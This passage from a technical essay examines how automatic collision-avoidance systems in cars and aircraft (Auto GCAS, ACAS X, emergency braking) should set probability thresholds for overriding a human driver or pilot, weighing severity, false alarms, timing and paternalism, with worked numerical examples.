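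A wrong decision adds an expected loss equal to the gap between q and the threshold, multiplied by (c + eL), so some wrong decisions do much more harm than others. If p is really 0.18, then q is 0.16 and the car should brake for the debris. Leaving the driver in control would add an expected loss of about 0.4, less than half the loss from one unneeded override.

Mistaking a person for debris makes L a hundred times too small. The computer would then use a threshold of 0.11 instead of 0.0012 and leave the driver in control, which adds an expected loss of about 63. The computer can avoid this by keeping both possibilities in the calculation. In the earlier plastic bag example, the probability of hitting a pedestrian if nobody acted was 0.06. With the driver from the running example, q for the pedestrian is 0.053. That is more than 40 times the threshold for a person, so the car should brake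 even though the object is probably a bag.

Motro and colleagues show that if the estimated probability is wrong by at most some amount, the extra expected loss is at most that amount times the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed collision. With the losses used here, an error of 0.01 in q adds at most 0.09 for debris, 0.8 for a parked car and 8 for a person. The computer therefore needs a more accurate probability when a missed collision would cause a greater loss. If it estimates that probability by sampling random futures, it has to draw more samples.

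### Counting severity only once

The formula requires a q that has not already been adjusted for severity. Some machine-learning systems make that adjustment during training by giving severe events more weight. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) used this method in programs that predicted failures of simulated wheeled robots about five seconds ahead. It assigned a cost of 1 to a path deviation, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision. Each training example had a weight of 1 plus twice its cost, so a collision would count 51 times as much as normal driving.

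With a simple statistical model, the weights raised the share of severe events predicted from 85.1 to 98.5 per cent, but also raised the false-positive rate from 14.3 to 33.3 per cent. Another version gave more weight to events at high speed, close to obstacles or with unreliable sensor readings. It predicted 99.8 per cent of severe events, with a false-positive rate of 49.9 per cent. When Ferzana compared methods at matched false-positive rates, the advantage shrank to 0.2 percentage points (98.6 per cent against 98.4). Ferzana concludes that most of the improvement came from a more cautious setting rather than a better ability to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. The robots never collided in the main simulation, so all its severe events were near misses.

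The training weights had much the same effect as a lower threshold, so a designer who also lowered the threshold for severe collisions would count severity twice. A weight of 51 multiplies the predicted odds of a collision by about 51. If the true probability were 0.001, just below the threshold of 0.0012 for a person, a well-fitted model would output about 0.05, which is about 40 times the threshold.

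Elkan warns more generally against economically incoherent cost tables. For instance, a designer might assign a cost to each collision the machine fails to prevent and also a benefit to each one it prevents. This counts the same harm twice and halves the threshold for the parked car from 0.012 to 0.006.

### Severity bands

The computer can recalculate the threshold for every new estimate of L, or it can sort collisions into a few severity bands with one threshold each. Bands are easier to test because engineers have fewer thresholds to check and can collect more data for each. They also suit severity estimates that are too rough to distinguish an L of 200 from an L of 250.

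The disadvantage of bands is that the threshold jumps at their edges. Suppose collisions with an L between 30 and 300 use the threshold for 100, and those between 300 and 3,000 use the threshold for 1,000. If L rises from 290 to 310, the threshold drops from 0.012 to 0.0012, whereas a continuous formula would lower it only from 0.0043 to 0.0040. If q is 0.005, the car would leave the driver in control at 290 and brake at 310. Small errors in the estimated speed could make the decision switch back and forth several times a second.

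A designer can reduce this switching by requiring L to move well past an edge before the band changes. Narrower bands make the jumps smaller, but even a wide band does limited harm. When L is 290, using the threshold for 100 adds an expected loss of at most about 1.9, roughly the loss from two unneeded overrides.

Designers can also derive a band's threshold from a safety standard. In the master's thesis *Statistical Safeguards*, Hjertén Brink (2024) does this for an industrial site with both human-driven and computer-driven vehicles. If two vehicles are likely to collide, the system stops every vehicle on the site. The international standard IEC 61508 limits the probability of failure per hour for each safety integrity level, a grade of required reliability. Hjertén Brink divides this limit by the expected number of encounters between vehicles per hour, with an allowance for unforeseen encounters.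 For level 2 and one encounter per hour, the threshold before that allowance is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

This method leaves out the cost of an unneeded stop, although Hjertén Brink calls a site-wide stop very costly. By the formula, a threshold of 1 in a million is right only if the loss prevented is about a million times the cost of an unneeded stop. In simulation, Hjertén Brink used a threshold of 1 in 10 million when the system knew which way the vehicles were heading and 1 in 100 million when it did not, on the grounds that the predicted positions are more spread out when the heading is unknown. But neither the severity of a collision nor the cost of a stop depends on what the system knows, so that uncertainty should affect the collision probability, not the threshold.

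### Why designers add a floor

A floor is a minimum value of q below which the machine never acts, however severe the collision would be. The formula alone has no floor, so if L were 100,000, the car would brake at a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

Such small probabilities are hard to estimate. If the computer draws 1,000 random futures and the true probability of a collision is 0.0012, it will find no collisions about 30 per cent of the time. Engineers also need about 2,500 independent situations without a collision to show that the probability in such situations is below 0.0012. A floor keeps the car from acting on differences that its computer and designers can't measure.

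Low thresholds can also make c higher than the designer assumed. In ordinary traffic, slight chances of a collision are probably far more common than large ones, so a car that acted on slight chances would brake often, and drivers might switch the system off. The formula treats each override separately, so it leaves out this effect unless the designer includes it in c.

Suppose the floor is 0.05. The car in the running example still brakes for the person, because q is 0.08. If q were 0.04, the car would leave the driver in control, although by the formula this would add about 31 to the expected loss. The floor has the same effect as capping the loss an override can prevent at 19 times the loss from an unneeded override, even when the likely victim is a child. To justify this floor, a designer therefore needs evidence that estimates below 0.05 are unreliable, or that frequent braking would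 do much more harm than c allows for. With better sensors, the same reasoning would justify a lower floor.

Requiring several sensor readings to agree has a similar purpose. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup emergency brake that uses this rule, among others, to avoid needless stops. The brake overrides an automated driving system, not a human driver. In simulations with crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.12 per cent) and failed to brake in 24.2 per cent of the 34,663 trials that would have ended in an avoidable collision. These misses are more acceptable than they would be in a car's only emergency brake, because the design relies on the main driving system to deal with objects that stay visible over several scans.

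Even a 1.12 per cent false-alarm rate could be too high on the road, where collisions are much rarer than in the simulation. If one crossing in 10,000 would end in an avoidable collision, the system would brake needlessly about 147 times for each time it braked correctly. By the formula, braking is then worthwhile only if the loss prevented is more than 147 times the loss caused by a needless stop.

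Such limits can also exclude minor collisions. When the car ahead braked, the same system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. In those 75, the car was slowly approaching a stopped car, and the system's measures of danger stayed below their limits until contact.

### Estimating whether the driver will accept the override

A driver may find an override justified even if no collision was coming. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decision-Making in Collision Avoidance Systems* (Brännström, Sandblom and Hammarstrand, 2013) accounts for this by estimating both whether the car must intervene to avoid a collision and whether the driver will accept the intervention. If the driver probably judges the situation to be critical, given what she can observe and predict, the framework treats acceptance as high and the car can brake earlier than it otherwise would.

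If the driver accepts an unneeded override as justified, c, the penalty for that override in the threshold formula, is lower. Suppose c is 0.2 if she finds it justified and 1 if she does not. If she has a 90 per cent chance of finding it justified, the average c is 0.28 and the threshold for light debris falls from 0.11 to 0.034, so the car should brake at a q of 0.08. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.10 and she keeps control at the same q.

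*Probabilistic Threat Assessment and Driver Modeling in Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Sandblom and Brännström, presents an earlier version of the framework. Using data from real sensors, they found that estimating whether the driver would accept an intervention was particularly useful when the driver could not easily predict another road user's path, such as when a playing child enters the road. The car cannot predict the child's path well either, so a system that required high certainty might wait too long to brake. But a driver who sees the child is likely to accept braking even if the child then turns back.

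A driver who has not seen the danger has no reason to judge the situation critical, so her estimated acceptance of an override may be low when she most needs help. A designer can guard against this by letting high acceptance lower the threshold without letting low acceptance block an override. Her low h also helps, because it raises q.

A driver's acceptance of an override also does not reduce the risk of a rear-end crash for people in the car behind. If that risk adds 9 to c, the threshold for debris is 0.54 when the driver is likely to approve and 0.55 when she is not. Brännström and colleagues used a simplified driver model and only a few types of collision, so their results support the general approach more than any particular estimate of acceptance.

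### Setting a limit on false alarms

Some designers set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that detects the most threats within that limit, so they don't have to put a value on a collision. Chen and colleagues use this method for aircraft because they do not want to adjust such values by hand when safety matters most. Their limit applies to the false-alarm rate divided by the time left before the aircraft are closest, so an early false alarm counts for less than a late one.

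In a simulated near miss, a probability threshold of 0.07 gave a false-alarm rate of 21.3 per cent. To meet the limit on false alarms, Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.17, which reduced the rate to about 7 per cent. They met the same limit for the geometric rule by shortening its look-ahead time from 30 seconds to 24, which reduced its false-alarm rate from 14.2 to 7 per cent.

This method still puts an implicit value on preventing a collision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a balance between detections and false alarms is equivalent to deciding how bad a missed detection is relative to a false alarm. If their computed probabilities were accurate and the system had only one chance to act, a threshold of 0.17 would mean that preventing a collision was worth about five false alarms. That would be far too low for a mid-air collision, but a system that doesn't raise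 the alarm at first has more chances to do so as the aircraft get closer.

A designer can limit the total harm from unneeded overrides and still let the threshold depend on severity. To prevent as much collision harm as possible within that limit, the designer multiplies c by the same factor at every level of severity until the total meets the limit. If the factor is 5, the thresholds in the worked example rise to 0.38 for debris, 0.059 for a parked car and 0.0062 for a person. Using one threshold for all three objects would prevent less harm within the same limit, because too many of the overrides would be for debris.

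Better evidence allows lower thresholds within the same limit. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, air traffic control issued an alert only if the systems on both aircraft had detected a conflict. A false alarm then required both systems to be wrong, so the threshold on each aircraft could fall from 0.17 to about 0.05. This arrangement had detected 90 per cent of the threats with 30 seconds left.

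More uncertainty about the other aircraft's path delays detection. When the system assumed a 10 per cent chance that the other aircraft would level off, it needed a higher threshold to stay within the limit. On a true collision course, it had detected 80 per cent of threats by the time 24 seconds remained, down from 94 per cent. When it assumed a 50 per cent chance, it had detected only 29 per cent by then.

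## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The threshold formula treats each decision as the car's only chance to act. But a car that leaves its driver in control can decide again a tenth of a second later. By then it may have another sensor reading, and the driver may have started to brake. However, the obstacle is also closer, and if the car waits too long it can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the car in the running example is 40 metres from what may be a parked car. It has one camera report, so q is about 0.08. That is above the threshold of 0.012 for a parked car, so by the formula the car should brake. But suppose a radar reading will arrive in 0.2 seconds, while there is still room to stop. As before, the radar confirms 95 per cent of true threats and 5 per cent of the camera's false reports. If the radar confirms the camera's report, q rises to 0.57. If it does not, q falls to about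 0.005, which is below the threshold, and the driver should keep control.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never brake | 8.0 |
| Brake now | 2.5 |
| Wait for the radar and brake only if it confirms the report | 2.0 |

Waiting is best here because it avoids nearly all the unneeded braking, although the car then fails to brake for one true threat in 20. Waiting remains best only if braking is almost as effective after the delay. If waiting reduced e, the share of the loss that braking removes, from 0.8 to below about 0.73, the car should brake at once.

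If the object may be a person, the threshold is 0.0012. Even without confirmation from the radar, a q of 0.005 is above that, so the car would brake whatever the radar showed. Waiting would use up room to brake without changing the decision. Greater severity can therefore justify acting sooner as well as acting on weaker evidence.

### The last safe intervention time

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) defines the last safe intervention time as the time left until a vehicle must start an emergency manoeuvre to avoid all unreasonable risk, assuming it follows its present plan until then. The system in the paper has no human driver. It chooses between several automated driving programs and brakes if none offers a safe path. The definition also works for overriding a human driver if the driver's predicted path replaces the program's plan.

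To find this time, the computer takes the planned path and replaces everything after a chosen moment with the emergency manoeuvre, which in this version is full braking. It then checks whether the predicted risk stays below a limit at every step of the combined path. The latest moment that passes this test is the last safe time to start the manoeuvre.

In the running example, full braking must start 1.25 seconds before the predicted impact, so the last safe intervention time is 0.75 seconds away when the obstacle appears. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest acting 0.1 to 0.3 seconds early to allow for delays in the brakes and steering. That leaves the car 0.45 to 0.65 seconds to collect evidence.

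A car that uses all of this time has to brake harder. If it starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it needs a steady 5 m/s² to stop in time. At 30 metres it needs 6.7 m/s², and at 25 metres it needs the full 8 m/s². Hanselaar and colleagues calculate that at 20 metres per second, a program that brakes at a more comfortable 3.5 m/s² must take over about 1.6 seconds before the last safe moment. The obstacle in the running example appears too late for that.

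Hanselaar and colleagues still let their system wait when it can, because a false detection may disappear at the next check and the program in control may correct its own mistake. If no emergency manoeuvre can remove all unreasonable risk, the vehicle brakes immediately, because even late braking reduces the impact speed.

The last safe moment also depends on how much risk the designer accepts. Hanselaar and colleagues define risk as probability times severity and set the limit at 0.25, which they say approximates the experimenter's subjective feeling of unreasonable risk. Their severity scale for collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists runs from 1 to 2, so the worst collision reaches the limit at a probability of 0.125 and the mildest at 0.25. This twofold difference is much smaller than the one in the worked example, where the threshold for a person was about a hundredth of the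 threshold for light debris.

### How Auto GCAS waits for the pilot

Auto GCAS waits until very little time is left before acting. Its goals, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to avoid the ground. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) explains the first goal as manoeuvring only when it is reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse. For example, according to the FAA VAIL Project, the system disables itself if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a wrong reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground.

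The computer continually predicts the path of a recovery, allowing for a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It compares this path with a terrain profile built from the highest stored elevation at each distance ahead. This gives the available reaction time, which is how much longer the aircraft could wait before starting the recovery and still clear the ground. Skoog prefers to measure this margin in time rather than distance because time accounts for the aircraft's speed, dive angle and performance. For example, recovering from a steep dive may take far more height than recovering from a shallow one.

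To decide how late the system should act, the developers measured how late pilots act on their own. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used the results to find the point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment at which the strongest possible recovery would still clear the ground.

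According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the developers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. The definition of the nuisance budget suggests that the 1.5 seconds is also available reaction time. If so, the system waits at least 0.7 seconds longer than an able pilot usually would. Skoog's test plan also uses 1.5 seconds, but as the least available reaction time that the testers allowed in their practice crashes. They started at 4 seconds or more and reduced the time in steps.

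Acting so late lets the system use the pilot's behaviour as evidence. Suppose the pilot is unconscious in one of every 10,000 dives towards the ground. With five seconds left, none of the other 9,999 pilots has pulled up yet, but all of them will, so q is 0.0001. With half a second left, 9,998 of them have pulled up. Only two aircraft are still diving, and one of them will crash unless the system acts, so q is 0.5.

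Under the one-step formula, the system would act much earlier. If a crash is 100,000 times as bad as an unneeded recovery, the threshold is about 0.00001. With five seconds left, q is already ten times that, so the system would interrupt 9,999 able pilots to save one. If it waits, it saves the same pilot and interrupts only one other. So it can be right to intervene late even though the crash is usually fatal. As long as the recovery still works, waiting does little harm and avoids almost all the unneeded overrides.

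The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes one such rescue. A student had lost consciousness in an F-16 when the aircraft rolled upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off. His instructor estimated that the student had been less than four seconds from death. The instructor was watching, but did not know at first whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft.

### Why pilots would not accept an earlier recovery

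Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so a version that acted earlier could save fewer lives. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground collision warnings or switch them off because so many were false. The designers of Auto GCAS aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of past ground collisions. Suppose one version prevented 98 per cent but acted early, and another prevented 90 per cent without bothering pilots. The early version would save fewer aircraft if pilots switched it off for more than about 8 per cent of their flying.

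Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and concluded that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots found a recovery acceptable if it used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and came neither too early nor too late. This is weak evidence about ordinary squadron pilots, who may trust the system less than people who have tested it, and Lyons's co-author Skoog managed the project. But the pilots' answers agree with earlier experience of warnings.

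The pilots also valued two arrows on the head-up display that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system would take over. The arrows give an attentive pilot another chance to act first. Lyons and colleagues caution that a pilot could also use them to fly closer to the ground than before.

Better predictions can reduce the conflict between preventing collisions and avoiding needless activations. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers after more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 project, to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations. A system that succeeds on the F-16 may not work as well on other aircraft, and an FAA-sponsored evaluation found that a version for small aircraft was prone to needless activations.

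### Working backwards from the possible outcomes

ACAS X, which is designed to keep aircraft from hitting one another, mostly advises pilots, so it has to act earlier than Auto GCAS to give them time to respond. On some Airbus airliners, including the A380, the autopilot can follow advice from TCAS, the system ACAS X was designed to replace. The advice becomes an override if the autopilot changes the flight path without the pilot asking it to, although the pilot can disconnect the autopilot.

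Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, states that TCAS contains rules "whose justification has been lost". Engineers who don't know why a rule exists cannot easily predict the effects of changing it. When engineers tried to correct one part of the system, the change had unexpected effects on other parts.

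Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed stating the costs explicitly and letting a computer derive the rules. In their simplest version, a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs a smaller amount, λ. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The computer looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in each state, which here means a combination of the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time to their closest approach and any advice already given:

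J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′. Because J(s) depends on J for the states that may follow s, the computer starts with the final outcomes and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming.

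Suppose the system has only two chances to alert, one early and one late, and an alert carries a penalty of 0.1. The probabilities here are invented. If the system stays silent at the early chance, the aircraft have a 30 per cent probability of converging at the late one and a 70 per cent probability of diverging. The computer solves the late decisions first.

| Late situation | Chance of near collision without an alert | Chance with an alert | Cost without an alert | Cost with an alert | Cheaper action |
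|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Alert |
| Diverging | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | Stay silent |

It then uses the lower expected loss in each row to decide whether to alert early. An early alert leaves a 0.01 chance of a near collision, so its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Staying silent has an expected loss of (0.3 × 0.20) + (0.7 × 0.01) = 0.067, so the system should wait.

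Silence is the better choice only because the system can still alert later. If it couldn't, the expected loss from silence would be (0.3 × 0.80) + (0.7 × 0.01) = 0.247, and the system should alert at once.

Waiting leaves a 3.7 per cent chance of a near collision, compared with 1 per cent after an early alert. Its expected loss is lower only because it avoids 70 per cent of the alerts. If a near collision counted as a loss of 10 instead of 1, the expected loss would be 0.20 for an early alert and 0.40 for waiting, so the system should alert early. It should also alert early if the loss from a near collision stayed at 1 but the chance of one after a late alert were 40 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

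Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to a simplified encounter lasting 20 seconds, with 2.14 million states, which a desktop computer could solve in seconds. They assumed that pilots take five seconds to respond. The resulting policy gave no alert when the aircraft were very close and had only a few seconds left, because an alert at that point would add a penalty and could no longer help. If pilots respond faster, late alerts become useful.

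Simpler timing rules use a probability threshold. One rule is to alert as soon as the probability of a conflict without an alert exceeds the threshold. Another is to wait until no available manoeuvre would keep the probability below the threshold. The second rule avoids many unneeded alerts but is more likely to act too late. Neither rule compares the cost of alerting now with the cost of the best decision later, as dynamic programming does.

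### Tuning the costs of ACAS X

The real system assigns more penalties than this. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) lists penalties for near collisions and for starting an alert, strengthening it or reversing it (for example, from "climb" to "descend"), as well as a small reward for ending an alert. A computer solves the problem before flight and stores the results in a table. During flight, the aircraft uses the table once a second to look up the action with the lowest penalty.

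Analysts set these costs by trial and error rather than by measuring them directly. They choose a set of costs, use a computer to derive the table, test it in simulated encounters, and change the costs if they dislike the result. Holland and colleagues did this nine times in 15 months, using millions of encounters generated from a model of US radar data and simulations of more than 100,000 encounters in which real aircraft had received TCAS alerts.

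The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Each reversal may have looked like the best option at the time, but no pilot could have followed the sequence. The analysts raised the penalty for a reversal and prohibited any further reversal in the same encounter by making its penalty infinite.

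Early versions also told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, even though they gave fewer alerts overall. To fix this, the analysts raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. The computer then more often chose advice that required little or no change in vertical speed.

By the ninth version, simulated collision risk was 59 per cent lower than with TCAS, and the system gave at most half as many alerts. Both errors could fall because ACAS X uses a better model of what the aircraft and pilots might do. These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, since the analysts tuned the costs on the same kinds of encounters that they used to evaluate it. The simulated pilots also followed a standard response model, and real pilots may respond differently.

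Explicit costs make the system easier to change later. TCAS Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. With ACAS X, an engineer can see the cost assigned to a reversal, change it and recompute the whole table. But a person may find the table impossible to follow, as Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge, so regulators have to trust the method that produced it.

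Analysts also have to record why they chose each cost, because a future engineer can't work that out from the number alone. The cost assigned to a reversal, for example, may have been chosen because it produced advice pilots would accept in the encounters tested. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest choosing λ to achieve a desired level of safety, because people find relative costs hard to judge. A λ chosen this way reflects the balance the designers settled on and is not independent evidence of how bad an alert is.

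### Fixed priorities or weighted costs

Auto GCAS ranks its goals, while ACAS X weights them against one another. Taken literally, a ranking never lets a lower goal outweigh a higher one, so no number of prevented crashes could justify one more nuisance recovery. Weighting allows that trade, but someone must specify how much worse a crash is than a nuisance recovery. If it is 100,000 times as bad, a change that prevents one more crash is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 100,000 nuisance recoveries.

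The difference between weighing costs and strictly forbidding harm matters most when the system itself causes harm. In simulations by Holland and colleagues, for every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without any system, about 15 occurred with ACAS X, and its advice caused about 8 of those. With TCAS, about 36 occurred, and the system caused about 16 of them. By weighted costs, the ACAS X result is excellent and better than that of TCAS, but a strict rule to do no harm would forbid both systems.

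Auto GCAS mainly ranks its goals and ACAS X mainly weighs costs, but neither follows its method strictly. Auto GCAS requires only reasonable certainty that it will do no harm, and it prevents as many crashes as it can while keeping nuisance within a limit. ACAS X assigns an infinite cost to repeated reversals, which makes the ban on them an absolute rule. A ranking is easier to explain to pilots and doesn't depend on disputed judgments about how much one harm counts against another, but weighted costs are more useful when every available action does some harm.

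The ranking suits Auto GCAS because waiting removes most of the uncertainty. Mountains do not move, so apart from errors in navigation and terrain data, the main unknown is whether the pilot will pull up. A car that waits until the last safe moment can also detect whether its driver has reacted. At 1.25 seconds before impact, a driver who has not braked can no longer stop in time, so unless she steers, h is close to zero and q is almost equal to p. But with a single camera report, p is still only about 0.09. The driver may not have braked because she is looking at her phone, or because she can see that the reported obstacle is a shadow. Whether the car should brake therefore still depends on how the harm of braking for nothing compares with the harm of a collision.

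## Justifying the weight given to severity

In the worked example, the car brakes for a possible person at a probability of 0.0012 but for light debris only at 0.11, because the invented figures make hitting a person 100 times as bad. Someone who accepts the threshold formula can still object to the figures, or to letting severity affect the threshold at all.

### The argument from expected harm

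The case for a severity-dependent threshold has three premises. A machine that acts on uncertain evidence will make errors wherever the threshold is set. Some errors do more harm than others. And equal expected harm deserves equal weight, so a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10 matters as much as a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000. The threshold should therefore be lower for a death than for a dented bumper, provided that braking is equally dangerous in both cases.

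The premise about errors is hard to dispute, because moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar point about self-driving cars, which accept some risk of collision whenever they drive. A car that accepted none would have what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which no path looks safe enough and the car stays where it is.

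The formula requires a measure of how much worse one harm is than another. Geisslinger and colleagues score harm from 0 to 1, using the probability of a serious injury. They deliberately don't decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and they leave out property damage and personal characteristics such as age. Grouping death with other serious injuries affects the threshold. On the injury figures given earlier, a pedestrian hit at 72 km/h is about 15 times as likely to die as one hit at 43 km/h, but only 2.4 times as likely to suffer a serious injury or die. A designer who counts deaths will therefore lower the threshold much more at high speed than one who puts all serious injuries in one category.

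The premise of equal weight is the easiest to dispute. Under the formula, 800 needless stops are about as bad as failing to prevent one collision with a person. Each stop bothers a different driver for a few seconds, and none of those drivers has a complaint comparable to the victim's. Someone who thinks small complaints never add up to a large one would want an even lower threshold. But needless stops are not always trivial. If one in 100,000 kills somebody in the car behind, the designer has to compare those deaths with the deaths that stopping prevents, and the number of each matters even to someone who refuses to add up annoyances.

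A person might also care more about the worst outcome than about the average. Some theories of rational choice allow this, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) notes that it can make an agent turn down free information because the information might mislead it. In the earlier example with a second sensor, a car built on such a theory might brake at once rather than wait 0.2 seconds for the radar, since the radar could fail to confirm a real obstacle. This attitude seems reasonable for one driver on one trip, but it is harder to defend for a designer whose rule will apply to millions of trips. Over that many trips, the total harm will be close to the expected harm, and extra caution about the worst case would increase it.

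### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If equal expected harm always deserves equal weight, a large enough loss can justify an override on almost no evidence. Suppose a petrol tanker approaches a school bus, and a collision would be 10 million times as bad as a needless stop. If braking removes 80% of the loss (e = 0.8), the tanker's threshold is a collision probability of about 1 in 8 million. The estimated probability would exceed that for nearly every shadow, so the tanker would brake constantly.

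Part of the problem is that the count of losses is incomplete. A tanker that keeps stopping will sometimes cause the kind of crash the stops are meant to prevent. If one needless stop in a million does so, the loss from an unneeded override, c, rises from 1 to 11. The threshold becomes eleven times as high, about 1 in 700,000. That is still absurdly low, so a fuller count does not resolve the objection.

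A floor stops the constant braking but makes the thresholds inconsistent. With a floor of 0.05, the parked car and the person in the worked example have the same threshold, although hitting the person is ten times as bad. Suppose the car also meets ten situations in which the object may be a person and q, the collision probability, is 0.04. The car would not brake in any of them, and the chance of at least one collision is 34 per cent. The difficulty of estimating such small probabilities may justify the floor, but it is hard to defend as a judgement about how bad the losses are.

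Geisslinger and colleagues propose a maximum acceptable risk, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. Their planner chooses a path above this limit only if no better path exists, so it would stay behind a group of cyclists rather than overtake them dangerously. A designer could apply the same limit to overrides, leaving the driver in control while the risk of her present course stays below it. The probability threshold for an override would then be the limit divided by the harm. With a limit of 0.01, the threshold would be 0.025 for a harm of 0.4 and 0.011 for a harm of 0.9. It could never fall below 0.01, because their harm scale stops at 1.

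A scale with a maximum therefore has a built-in floor, with the same drawback. The scale cannot represent any harm to a person worse than the worst injury on it. A limit of this kind also ignores the harm done by needless braking. Geisslinger and colleagues do not choose a value for the limit. They point out that authorities already set one implicitly, for example through speed limits, and want a public debate about how much risk people will accept in exchange for mobility.

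### What a threshold of 0.01 implies

Many people dislike putting a price on injury or death. A designer who avoids doing so by choosing a fixed threshold has still set a ratio, which anyone can work out by turning the formula round:

eL ÷ c = (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold

A threshold of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, so the designer is treating the harm that one correct override removes as equal to the harm from 99 unneeded ones. If e is 0.8, the collision itself counts as much as about 124 unneeded overrides. If the threshold is the same for every collision, that ratio applies to both a scraped bumper and the death of a child.

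We can check the ratio by expressing both harms in money. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at 10 million dollars. The pedestrian in the running example has a 62 per cent risk of dying in a full-speed collision, so preventing that collision is worth 6.2 million dollars. A threshold of 0.01 implies that a needless stop costs one ninety-ninth of that, or about 63,000 dollars. This would be reasonable only if about one needless stop in 160 killed somebody. A designer who doubts that needless stops kill so often should choose a lower threshold or explain which figure is wrong.

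The designer could reply that the ratio is only a by-product of a rule chosen for another reason, such as respect for the driver's authority. This is fair if the reason is good. The ratio is also misleading when the machine will have later chances to act. But people suffer the same losses whatever the designer's reason was.

A designer can also set the threshold without using money, by comparing the serious injuries that needless stops cause with those that correct stops prevent. If one needless stop in 1,000 seriously injures someone and a correct stop prevents 0.72 serious injuries on average, the threshold is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.72), or 0.0014. This works only when there is traffic behind the car. On an empty road a needless stop injures almost nobody, so the threshold would be close to zero and the car would brake for every flicker in its camera image. To prevent that, the designer has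 to give some weight to annoyance and to the driver's wish to control her own car.

### Risk to the operator and risk to others

An override that protects only the operator is paternalistic, because it interferes with her for her own good. Suppose a driver takes a corner fast on a closed track, where a crash would hurt only her. If she understands and accepts the danger, the severity of her possible injuries is a weaker reason to take control from her.

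*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) recommends that a person should be able to overrule a machine that refuses their order for their own safety. In a car, this means an intervention the driver can resist rather than a full override. The paper's example is a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon thinks necessary. This example fits the recommendation badly because most of the risk falls on the patient, and the surgeon cannot accept it on the patient's behalf.

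Most overrides do not contradict a choice of this kind. A driver looking at her phone has not accepted the risk of hitting a stopped car she hasn't seen, and an unconscious pilot cannot accept any risk. Philosophers use the term "soft paternalism" for interfering with uninformed or involuntary choices, which is much easier to justify than overruling someone who knows what she is doing.

A designer can include this distinction by dividing the loss from a collision in two:

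L = w × loss to the operator + loss to others

The weight w is 1 if the operator has not accepted the risk and lower if she clearly has. Suppose hitting the barrier would do the driver 1,000 units of harm. With w at 1, the threshold is 0.0012. With w at 0.1, it is 0.012, so a collision must be ten times as likely before the car overrides her. The driver cannot accept the risk for a passenger, so if a passenger would suffer the same harm, the weighted harm L is 100 + 1,000 and the threshold falls to 0.0011. A car can rarely detect whether a driver has accepted a risk or failed to notice it, so on ordinary roads w should probably stay close to 1.

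An operator's consent is not enough to justify endangering other people. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* points out that operators who overrule a machine to protect themselves can endanger other workers. When a driver steers against an automatic intervention, her resistance is evidence that the intervention may be wrong, but she cannot give the car permission to hit a cyclist. There is still a good reason to let her resist, because she may have seen something the sensors missed, but that reason no longer applies if the car has better information than she does.

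### The driver behind

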